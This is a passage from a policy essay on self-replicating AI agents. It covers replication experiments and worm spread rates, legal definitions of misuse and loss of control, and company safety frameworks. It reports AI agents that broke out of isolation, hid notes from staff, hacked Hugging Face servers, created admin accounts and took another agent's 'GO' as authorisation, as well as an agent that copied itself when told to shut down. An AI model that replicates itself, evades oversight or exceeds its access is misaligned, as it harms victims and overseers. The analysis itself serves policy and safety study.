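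The phrase "months away" is based on a projection that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Zhou and Freeman call this a rough estimate. They also found that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This suggests that spreading could become easier as it goes on.

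Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers had used their own software to launch the agents, told them to spread, and left the target machines open. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. His first two points are good objections to reading the experiment as evidence that AI will start spreading by itself. They have little force if it is read as evidence of what a person could launch deliberately, because a criminal would also start the agent and tell it to spread. The open machines are a problem for both readings, since a real attacker would have to get in.

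### How fast copies could spread

If every agent makes one copy of itself each hour and nothing interferes, one agent becomes 2<sup>*n*</sup> agents after *n* hours, or 1,024 after ten. An hour per copy is plausible, since Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes. But this total is an upper limit, and none of the experiments came near it.

Palisade's own chain grew more slowly. Each copy attacked only one new machine, so the number of running agents rose by one per round. After three rounds there were four, whereas doubling would have produced eight.

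Failed attempts slow growth further. If each attempt takes an hour and works one time in three, about the rate for Qwen3.6-27B, the expected number of agents grows by a third every hour. Growth is still exponential, and the total would reach about 18 after ten hours and pass 1,024 after about a day. At the 6% success rate from the third target in Palisade's larger series, passing 1,024 would take about five days. A low success rate therefore slows the spread but does not stop it, as long as there are more machines to infect and nobody removes the copies.

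In Toronto, the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, or some 16 machines. That is one or two new machines in every ten hours. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, for several reasons:

- The agent consulted its model hundreds of times for each target, to examine the machine, choose a plan and write the attack.
- More than half of its break-in attempts failed.
- The shared pool of GPUs did not grow as the worm spread, so new copies may have added little speed. This is an inference from the set-up, and Guan and colleagues warn that an attacker who started with a single suitable machine might do worse.
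- The network ran out of easy targets. With only 33 machines, even perfect doubling would have to stop soon after the fifth round.

Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a worm on household devices to take days, not hours, to double. If it doubled every three days, it would reach 1,024 copies in a month.

These speeds give defenders more time than they had with WannaCry, which infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days, but it may still not be enough. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the security company Mandiant that organisations typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. The Toronto worm reached half its network well before ten days had passed. A worm this conspicuous would probably be noticed sooner on a well-monitored network, but few small companies and almost no households have such a network.

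The experiments don't show how many machines a real launch would reach. That depends on how many exposed machines an agent could find, and in every experiment the agent received its targets in advance.

### Whether a large model could spread unnoticed

Some security experts doubt that large models could spread far unnoticed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins says that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company's network would probably look suspicious. He does not think that a model as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable, could feasibly replicate now, because it needs too much computing power.

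He is probably right about the largest models, some of which may have more than 5 trillion parameters and can run only in data centres. That limits what a criminal can launch, but the models that spread in these experiments were much smaller. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, and Qwen3.6-27B takes up less. Air and colleagues accept that the transfers, GPU use and network scanning would all leave traces. They add that AI companies and research laboratories move large models every day, and that the agents in the experiments used several transfer methods, so there was no single pattern to look for.

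The size argument applies even less to the Toronto design, in which most copies contain no weights. Only machines with a suitable GPU would receive those large files. The others would exchange text with the GPU machines, and that traffic is much easier to overlook.

### Why a human launcher faces fewer barriers

Air and colleagues distinguish two threats relevant to their results. A human could deliberately deploy self-replicating AI, or a rogue agent could replicate on its own initiative. They expect the rogue agent to face additional barriers. If it runs on one of the best closed models, it has to steal or recreate its weights and then obtain specialised hardware. It also needs a reason to replicate, and current systems may have no lasting motivation to do so. The UK's AI Security Institute saw success on its replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but reported no spontaneous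 attempts.

A person who wants the AI to spread can supply most of what the rogue agent lacks. The person has the motive and can download open weights without stealing anything. The harnesses behind Palisade's Qwen agents are also free to download, and a suitable GPU costs one or two dollars an hour to rent. Air and colleagues think even people with few resources may soon be able to launch self-spreading agents. They expect improvements in smaller models to lower the barriers to rogue agents too.

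Watkins also thinks the more immediate worry is human attackers rather than rogue AI systems "roaming the internet". Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and people have indeed been releasing worms for decades. Attackers also appear willing to delegate work to AI. Guan and colleagues cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which its Claude Code agent did 80–90% of the work. Human operators stepped in at only four to six decision points per campaign.

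Researchers have demonstrated every stage of the break-in case, but only against weak targets that they provided. A real criminal would have to find victims and get past their defences. A government unit is better placed to do that, because it can pay specialists to choose targets and add the concealment that the Toronto team left out. Guan and colleagues suggest that states could use such a worm to gain lasting access to selected systems, which would suit an intelligence service better than infecting everything within reach.

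An agent that rents servers doesn't need to break into them, but copying itself can still fail. Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of the 28 runs in which it had administrator control, and Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen in 29 of 35. An agent that rents its servers would have that control from the start and could try again if an installation failed. Earning enough money may be harder. At one or two dollars an hour, a copy that runs all day on its own GPU has to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover the rent. None of these experiments tested whether an agent could do that.

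## Misuse, loss of control, and launches that are both

A criminal's self-spreading agent could involve both misuse and loss of control. Misuse concerns a person's harmful purpose, and loss of control concerns whether people can still direct or stop the system. Similarly, a fire that someone set deliberately can also be out of control.

Dividing cases between misuse law and the approval-based bans works only if misuse and loss of control rarely overlap. Whether they overlap depends on how one classifies cases. Some sources classify them by who or what caused the harm, some by what people intended, and some by whether anyone can still stop the system.

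### Where the main sources put a deliberate launch

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside sort AI risks by cause in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They put deliberately unleashed agents under malicious use, next to bioterrorism, and keep a separate category for "rogue AIs" that escape human control because they are hard to control. Their example of an unleashed agent is ChaosGPT, which somebody built on GPT-4 in 2023 and told to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, which they attribute partly to its inability to survive and spread. The 2026 experiments with self-spreading agents make that explanation less reassuring.

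The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review for governments that Yoshua Bengio chairs, sorts risks by cause but defines loss of control by outcome. Its 2026 edition, like the first, lists malicious use separately and places loss of control under malfunctions, which suggests that a deliberate launch belongs elsewhere. But the definition in the 2025 edition covers any AI system that comes to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", and doesn't specify how the system got there. A criminal's agent that nobody can stop fits that definition, even though a chapter on malfunctions is an odd place for it.

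Intention matters more in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which separates misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider systemic risks. It ties misuse to malicious actors who exploit a model on purpose. The break-in case is clearly misuse in this sense. The rented-server case is harder to place, because the user launches the agent on purpose but without malice, and the result is not an operating error either. Loss of control is the closest fit, though the case may not fit any of the categories.

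For Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found no agreed definition of loss of control. They proposed to grade events by how much harm they do and how hard it is to interrupt them:

- A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
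- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

These grades do not depend on whether a human wanted the event. Intent does matter in the playbook's account of what causes a loss of control. That account includes only malfunctions, either misalignment (roughly, the system pursues something its developers or users did not intend) or some other technical failure. An agent that spreads exactly as its criminal owner asked has not malfunctioned, so the account does not cover it.

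Apollo Research's playbook leaves some room for human choice. It describes a route to danger in which developers and deployers deliberately give capable systems wide access, perhaps because they underestimate the risk or want a short-term gain. That description fits a reckless authorizer. But in the playbook, such people only create the conditions for a disaster, which still requires a malfunction.

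The grades are also weak at classifying self-spreading AI, because Stix and colleagues used economic cost to measure both harm and persistence, meaning how hard an event is to interrupt, and gave each scenario the same figure for both. They drew the line between a Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, based on a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. This matters little for their own analysis, because the 12 scenarios they plotted all cost at least $30 billion. But a worm that cost each victim $500 would have to infect 2.8 million machines to get past the lowest grade, even if nobody knew how to stop it. An agent that quietly rented servers for years, paid its bills and was under no one's control would score low for persistence because it caused little economic damage. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect measure.

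### Whose control

A worm that obeys a criminal is outside its victims' control but still under the criminal's. In the *International AI Safety Report*'s wording, loss of control means that a system is outside anyone's control, so this worm does not qualify. The IDAIS scientists used the same phrase to define loss of control at their 2025 meeting in Shanghai, and they apparently meant a system that nobody controls rather than one that the wrong person controls.

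The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers instead to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If "humans" includes the criminal, the result is the same. If it means the people responsible for the model, the worm is out of control from launch, since neither the developer nor the owners of the hacked machines can stop it. But that reading is too broad. The developer of an open-weight model loses the ability to shut down other people's copies once it releases the weights, so every harmless download would count as a loss of control.

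Other industries do not agree on what "loss of control" means. Stix and colleagues found that US defence documents sometimes use the term when an adversary gains control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, even though someone is still controlling it. Aviation rules for drones use it when the remote pilot, whoever that is, can no longer command the aircraft. The break-in agent would count as a loss of control from the start in the defence sense, but in the drone sense only once the criminal could no longer steer it.

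The defence sense is closer to what victims care about, but it would make "loss of control" cover any dangerous technology in the wrong hands, including much ordinary crime. That is a good reason to prefer the "anyone's" sense, provided that something else deals with the agents that criminals do control.

### One launch in three stages

Suppose the criminal in the break-in case launches an agent to steal passwords. At first the criminal directs its copies through a server. They report to it, take new orders from it and would stop on command.

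Then the criminal loses that server, perhaps because the police seize it. The copies keep following their original orders, and the criminal is content, since the passwords still arrive by another route. In some launches, the criminal would be unable to recall the copies from the start. This would happen if the criminal used the design of Palisade's chain without adding a stop command.

Eventually the copies do something the criminal opposes. They might empty the criminal's own accounts, or attack a hospital the criminal had told them to leave alone.

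The table also includes a definition that Stix and colleagues quote from RAND, a US research institute. It applies only when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI and this failure leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".

| Definition | The criminal directs the agent | The criminal approves but cannot recall it | The agent acts against the criminal's wishes |
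|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: harm from a person's harmful use | Yes | Yes | Yes, if causing the harm is enough; doubtful if the person must have wanted that kind of harm |
| Loss of control, *International AI Safety Report* (2025 wording) | No | Yes, unless someone else has a clear way to stop it | Yes, with the same exception |
| Loss of control, EU code of practice | No, if the criminal is one of the "humans" | Yes | Yes |
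| Loss of control, RAND | No | No, if the criminal's intentions are the ones that count | Yes, if the consequences are serious enough |
| Loss of control, Apollo Research | No, because nothing has malfunctioned | No, for the same reason | Yes, if a malfunction is the cause; the grade depends on the damage |

The definitions disagree most about the middle column. If control means an ability, the criminal loses control when the server is lost, even if the criminal is pleased with the agent. Under definitions that require unintended consequences or a malfunction, losing the server is not yet a loss of control.

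I doubt outsiders could tell at the time whether a case is misuse, loss of control, or both, because the victim sees an infected machine in all three. Even the criminal may not know, since someone satisfied with an agent has no reason to test whether the stop command still works.

An approval-based ban makes the wrong distinction for this launch. It treats the first two columns alike because the criminal approves in both, even though the danger changes most between them. Before the server is lost, the police could end the outbreak by catching one person and obtaining the stop command, but afterwards they would have to find the copies.

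The rented-server case starts in the middle column, or moves there once the first copies run on machines the user doesn't know about. The hosting companies could switch those machines off, but they don't know which ones they are, so it is debatable whether anyone has a "clear path" to regaining control. If nobody does, this is loss of control without misuse, because earning money is not a harmful purpose. The ban's drafters wrote it to prevent loss of control, but it does not cover this launch because a human approved it.

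A government unit that can still recall its agent stays in the first column, whatever the target country thinks of the operation. If the recall signal fails, neither country controls the agent, even though the unit's orders are as valid as before.

### An incident that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off, and the agents went looking for the test's answers. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the incident, it said the agents were pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal".

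OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. During training in May, some began leaving notes for one another in an internal service for installing software. Staff rebuilt the service in early July, which happened to erase the notes, but by 8 July agents had set up a new message board and got back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, collected login details and downloaded four private code repositories.

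The activity spread because agents recruited one another. Agents in separate test runs found the message board and joined in, and some dropped their own tasks to work for what they called the "swarm". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the board, and the hesitant agent took this as authorisation and continued. Any rule that depends on approval therefore needs to specify human approval, so that one agent's approval of another doesn't count.

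There is no sign that the agents replicated. Neither OpenAI's August summary nor Hugging Face's disclosure mentions an agent setting up its own weights on another machine, although neither expressly rules it out. The technical report describes remote control, with a small script on Hugging Face's servers fetching the agents' commands and sending back the results. A ban on self-replication would probably not have applied, with or without an approval condition.

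Nobody had a harmful purpose, so this was not misuse. It was arguably loss of control under the EU code, because staff could not reliably direct the models. It does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because OpenAI regained control. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 25 July, it had ended all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" that shows loss-of-control incidents are now possible, and adds that others may deliberately use comparable models to carry out attacks.

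### The case for keeping the categories apart

A narrow red line is easier to agree on. Governments define online crime differently, and some run their own hacking units, but none gains from an AI system that nobody can stop. A narrow line is also easier to verify, because an inspector can test whether a model tries to copy itself unasked but can't learn from such tests what its future users will want.

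Police, courts and extradition treaties already deal with hacking, though imperfectly. When Hugging Face found the intrusion, it reported it to law enforcement, as a company would after any break-in. A new international body for AI red lines would be poorly suited to trying theft cases.

The strongest point is that the remedies differ, as OpenAI's response shows. The company is training its models to stop safely when a task proves impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions, and has extended its automatic monitoring of their written reasoning. It also found that its production harness and standing instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. But in the break-in case, the criminal writes the harness and instructions and switches off any monitoring. Apollo Research's advice to give a system only the permissions it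 needs has the same limit, because it is meant for people who want to stay in control. The threat of prison may deter a criminal, but it will not correct a misaligned model.

### Objections to the split, and the replies

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe questioned the division between misuse and accidents in *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure* (2019). They argued that it focuses attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Much of the opportunity to prevent harm lies earlier, in the conditions that made that step likely. For a self-spreading agent, those conditions include the release of capable open weights and the number of badly protected machines, and they are the same whether a criminal launches the agent or it starts spreading by itself.

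Someone can accept all this and still defend the split. Almost every harm has a long causal history, and a legal rule has to apply to somebody at some point in it, since nobody can prosecute a market for being competitive. Better server security would help against both kinds of launch, but governments can pursue it without merging the categories.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a different complaint in a 2023 forum post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He objected that "accident" makes a disaster sound like an innocent mistake, when the people involved may have knowingly taken the risk. The rented-server user knowingly takes such a risk.

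The OpenAI incident gives Krueger's point some support, although it does not show that anyone was reckless. Calling it an accident is accurate about what the company intended, but leaves largely open what people there could have known. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to a test in which agents were using the board, and advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not realise what the board meant. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

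One reply is that the word "accident" does not imply innocence, since investigators routinely find negligence behind air accidents. Another is that lawmakers can add recklessness to the mental states that misuse law covers, as criminal law has long done for other dangerous acts. The rented-server user would then face a penalty, and the red line could stay narrow.

This answers the question of blame well, but it helps less with the copies, which keep running after a conviction. It also assumes that people know which category they are dealing with, and Hugging Face at first did not. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI revealed its role, refers throughout to an attacker and speculates about whether that attacker had used a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, either of which would have suggested misuse. The company had to contain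 the intrusion before it could learn that no criminal was behind it.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse its attack logs with leading commercial models, safety filters meant to prevent misuse blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The remedies for misuse and loss of control may differ, but incident responders have to work with both.

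The division of labour is therefore reasonable when the launcher can still recall the agent, or when the agent spreads without anyone intending it. It works badly when someone deliberately launches an agent that can no longer be recalled. Punishment affects only the launcher, and better training by the developer cannot change weights already in circulation. Someone still has to find the copies and switch them off. In the rented-server case, that falls to hosting companies, which did not launch the agent and may not know they are running it.

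## How AI safety laws and company policies classify a deliberate launch

A person who downloads a model and launches it has almost no duties under AI safety laws. The EU, California and New York wrote those laws for companies that train large models. These companies must look for dangerous capabilities, publish how they manage them and report serious incidents. Any punishment for the criminal in the break-in case comes from ordinary computer crime law.

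The distinction between misuse and loss of control therefore matters less here than in an approval-based ban, which fails if it exempts a launch because a human approved it. If a launch falls under both headings in a developer's risk assessment, the developer just has to assess it twice. Problems arise when a launch fits neither heading, or when the model is too small for its developer to have any duties.

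### The EU's two headings

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. *Recital 110* distinguishes "potential intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control". It also lists models that copy themselves as a risk, whether or not anyone approved the copying. But a recital only explains a law, so it creates no duties.

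The details are in the safety chapter of the code of practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those that follow the safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

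The code lists self-replication as one possible cause of loss of control. It defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and helping them attack on a larger scale.

A provider that considers the break-in case must address both. The criminal's approval makes no difference, because the assessment comes before release. It also doesn't matter that the provider's own staff would never launch a worm, because the code defines "use" of a model to include use by other people. Providers should also consider whether a model tends towards "lawlessness", meaning it acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in its position would have. An agent that breaks into computers shows that tendency even if its user told it to.

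The code's loss-of-control category covers the rented-server agent, which falls outside cyber offence because it attacks nobody. The code also lists the ability to self-replicate and the level of human oversight among possible sources of risk. None of the American texts covers this case as clearly.

The Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so a government unit's own agent may fall outside it. A company that sells a general-purpose model must still consider what hostile states might do with it if the code's term "malicious actors", which the code doesn't define, includes states.

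Signatories to the code may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks later become unacceptable, they have to restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards. This works poorly for open weights, because withdrawing a model does not remove copies already in circulation. The code's protections against theft also end once the provider publishes the weights.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that a package of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendments postponed other parts of the Act but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. They also added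 two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, which the National Law Review describes as targeting AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The EU has not added a prohibition on self-replication.

### California's "developer or user"

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

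The statute's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, limits this to incidents in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
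- It evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The last phrase is ambiguous when a model obeys a criminal user but not its developer. The model qualifies if it only has to escape the control of one of them, but not if it has to escape both, because the criminal still controls it.

Ordinary usage slightly favours the first reading, since someone who evades "the police or the army" has usually evaded at least one of them. The legislature's findings weigh against it. There, the legislature attributes catastrophic risks to "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples, which suggests that the clause on evading control was for malfunctions. An early New York State Senate print of the RAISE Act used nearly the same phrase in a list of things developers should test for, and named misuse separately. That is weak evidence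 about a California statute, but it suggests that people who drafted such bills did not regard obeying a bad user as evading control.

The definition also requires the model itself to do the evading, so a model that merely obeys a criminal probably does not meet this part of the definition. A criminal who talks a model past its developer's safety filter is the one evading the developer's control, though the model arguably evades it if it disables the filter on its own while pursuing the criminal's task. If the model's weights are open, the developer has little control left to evade.

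This hardly matters in the break-in case, because the clause on cyberattacks covers it. The criminal's approval doesn't take the attack outside the clause, which concerns oversight of the attack itself, and one instruction at the start is not meaningful supervision. Oddly, the attack might fall outside the clause if the criminal watched every break-in and corrected the agent's mistakes. A developer still has to plan for both kinds of criminal, because it can't know in advance how closely a user will supervise an agent.

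The rented-server case is harder to classify. Renting servers is not a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes. The agent hasn't clearly evaded its user's control either, because the user never kept a way to recall it. Even if a court read "evading" broadly, the risk would have to include mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Copies that pay for their servers and harm nobody would fall far short of that threshold.

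SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not plan for a lawful launch by an American intelligence agency. The exclusion does not cover foreign governments, so a launch that was lawful in Russia or France would still count as a risk if the model could cause enough harm.

After a launch, the developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but the statute doesn't specify whose control. Members of the public may also report incidents, so a hosting company that found dangerous copies on its servers could use the same channel, though the statute doesn't require it to.

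### The clause New York removed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act would attribute harm inflicted by another person to the AI developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable means could have prevented or reduced the harm (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

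The early print had been tougher on developers. It required only that they had made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

In a case about a criminal who downloaded an open-weight frontier model, the two sides would have argued mainly over the word "probable." Suppose one downloader in a million would launch a worm and five million people download the model. Any particular downloader is extremely unlikely to launch one, but the chance that at least one of them will is over 99%. The developer would have asked the court to consider the individual downloader, and the state would have asked it to consider the whole group. Considering the whole group seems better for a decision to publish weights, because the developer makes that decision once for everybody.

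The developer could also have argued that the criminal would have used a rival's model instead, so its own release was not a substantial factor. That argument grows stronger as more capable models become available.

The courts will not have to settle this, because the clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the earlier text and replaced it with one very close to California's. Gluck's updated comparison (2026) confirms that the two states now define catastrophic risk identically and that the "probable consequence" test is gone.

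The risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to a catastrophe must now be foreseeable, but nobody has to show that a particular kind of criminal was likely to come along. This standard is easier to meet, and experiments with self-spreading agents make it easier still, because a developer can no longer claim that such agents are far-fetched. The developer could still dispute that the harm would be large enough.

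The amended RAISE Act lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm, but does not specify when courts should accept this argument. It has little use under RAISE, because the state can penalise a company for failing to publish its framework, report an incident or follow its own rules, but not for the harm itself. The argument would matter more if victims sued under other laws.

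The amendments also removed two useful definitions. Under the 2025 version, a reportable safety incident could include a frontier model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" or malicious use of the model's weights. Both required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A break-in launch would have fallen under the second definition but not the first, because the criminal requested it. Few other texts deal so directly with both unrequested actions by an agent and its use by the wrong person.

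### The federal bill

Apollo Research points out that loss of control appears in SB 53, the EU code and a US federal bill. The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has the longest definition. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill, which would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing. It is not law, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists its referral to a committee in September 2025 as the latest action.

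Under the bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system that breaks rules set by its "human designers or operators", or pursues goals that they did not intend. The wording is ambiguous in the same way as California's. The break-in agent does what its operator wants but probably not what its designers want. If breaking the designers' rules is enough, almost any misuse of a model is also a loss of control.

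Another part of the definition covers a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". It doesn't specify whose mechanisms these are or on whose orders the system subverts them. The Fudan agent that copied itself whenever it received a shutdown signal would fit, although humans had installed that behaviour. The rented-server agent might not, because its user never built a shutdown mechanism for it to subvert.

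The bill lists weaponization separately, but only weaponization by foreign adversaries, foreign terrorist organizations or other adversaries of the US government. This covers a launch by a hostile state but probably not one by an ally. An ordinary password thief is not obviously an adversary of the government, so the thief's launch counts only if it threatens critical infrastructure or fits the definition of loss of control.

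Unlike the state laws, the bill might reach some of the people who launch agents. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced AI system for use in commerce. A criminal who retrained a very large open-weight model to stop it refusing requests could qualify, and would owe at least $1 million a day for deploying it without joining the testing programme. Criminals would not volunteer for the tests, but the government could pursue them for an additional violation. SB 53 appears to exclude such a person, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power.

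| Instrument | Break-in case | Rented-server case | State case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Cyber offence and loss of control | Loss of control | Probably both, for a general-purpose model; the Act excludes systems solely for defence or national security |
| SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | Covered as an unsupervised cyberattack; "evading control" is doubtful | Doubtful | Covered in the same way, except for lawful US federal activity |
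| Federal bill (not law) | Loss of control, if breaking the designers' rules is enough | Doubtful | Weaponization, if the state is a US adversary |

The table assumes that the model is large enough for the instrument to apply. The state laws also require a risk of catastrophic harm.

### Models below the thresholds

The models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiments are probably too small for these rules. A common estimate of the computing power needed to train a model is

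operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to adjust the weights. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3.6-27B used the same amount, its training took 6 × (27 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (36 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

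The American texts set their threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training. The EU presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that bring systemic risk once its training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Two of the other Qwen models use only some of their parameters for each token. The ending "A10B" in a model's name means about 10 billion parameters are active at a time, and the estimate should count only the active parameters.

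| Model that copied itself | Active parameters | Estimated operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 58% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 22% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6.5% | 0.65% |

These figures leave out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts towards its threshold. Qwen3.6-27B would reach the EU threshold if later training added about 70% to its estimate, which is conceivable. The total would have to be 17 times as high to reach the American threshold. The conclusion is therefore secure for the American texts but only probable for the EU.

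This is true even though Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, because California's and New York's duties concern a developer's frontier models, and none of these three models would be a frontier model.

A provider whose model falls below the EU threshold has no duty to assess loss of control or cyber offence. If the model is also free and open-source, the code's documentation commitments don't apply either. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the largest models, but the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A far less capable model can still be good enough to spread between badly protected servers.

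The 2025 version of RAISE would have partly closed this gap with a clause that the final Act lacks. The clause covered smaller models that a developer had trained by distillation (using a larger model's output to teach a smaller one), if the larger model was a frontier model and the computing cost exceeded $5 million. If each GPU costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion operations per second, training Qwen3.6-27B would have cost about $8 million, so the clause could have applied if Alibaba distilled the model from a frontier model and counted as a large developer. The smallest model in the table would have cost under $1 million, so the clause would not have covered it.

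There is a reasonable case for high thresholds. Dangerous capabilities usually appear first in the largest models, so testing those gives everyone some warning, and small companies avoid a burden they could hardly bear. But California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that this may require more legislation.

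The statute's built-in review is unlikely to help. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, with the aim of keeping it at the frontier of AI development. That aim gives the department a reason to raise the threshold as the largest models grow, even though models that need less computing power are gaining the ability to self-replicate.

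### Company frameworks

SB 53 and RAISE let large developers choose the capability thresholds in their own frameworks. Each state's attorney general can seek a penalty when a company breaks its own rules, but not for crossing a replication threshold the company never set.

Two leading companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally made it one of the triggers for ASL-3, a tier of stricter safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, moved replication from the tracked capabilities, which can delay a release, to a category for further research. On this account, neither company would now delay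 a model just because it could replicate.

Company policies have treated cyber misuse differently. The same version of OpenAI's framework kept cybersecurity among its tracked capabilities. Anthropic's version 2.0 listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold.

The companies' change on replication is defensible if the concern is an AI system that spreads unasked, because a company can monitor separately for any tendency to do so. It is harder to defend for deliberate launches, because a human supplies the motive. A customer can't make a closed model copy its own weights but can use it to spread another model, as Palisade did when it used Claude to spread Qwen. A test of whether Claude could copy itself would miss this risk, while a test of its hacking ability would catch part of it. Cyber thresholds are therefore the more useful safeguard when the launch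 involves breaking into computers.

A cyber threshold does not cover the rented-server case. The EU code partly fills this gap for the largest models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it in 2025, which commits them to assessing self-replication as a source of loss of control even if their own frameworks leave it out. If the user chooses a small open-weight model instead, probably no developer has to consider the launch.

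## What criminal and civil law can do to the person who launches it

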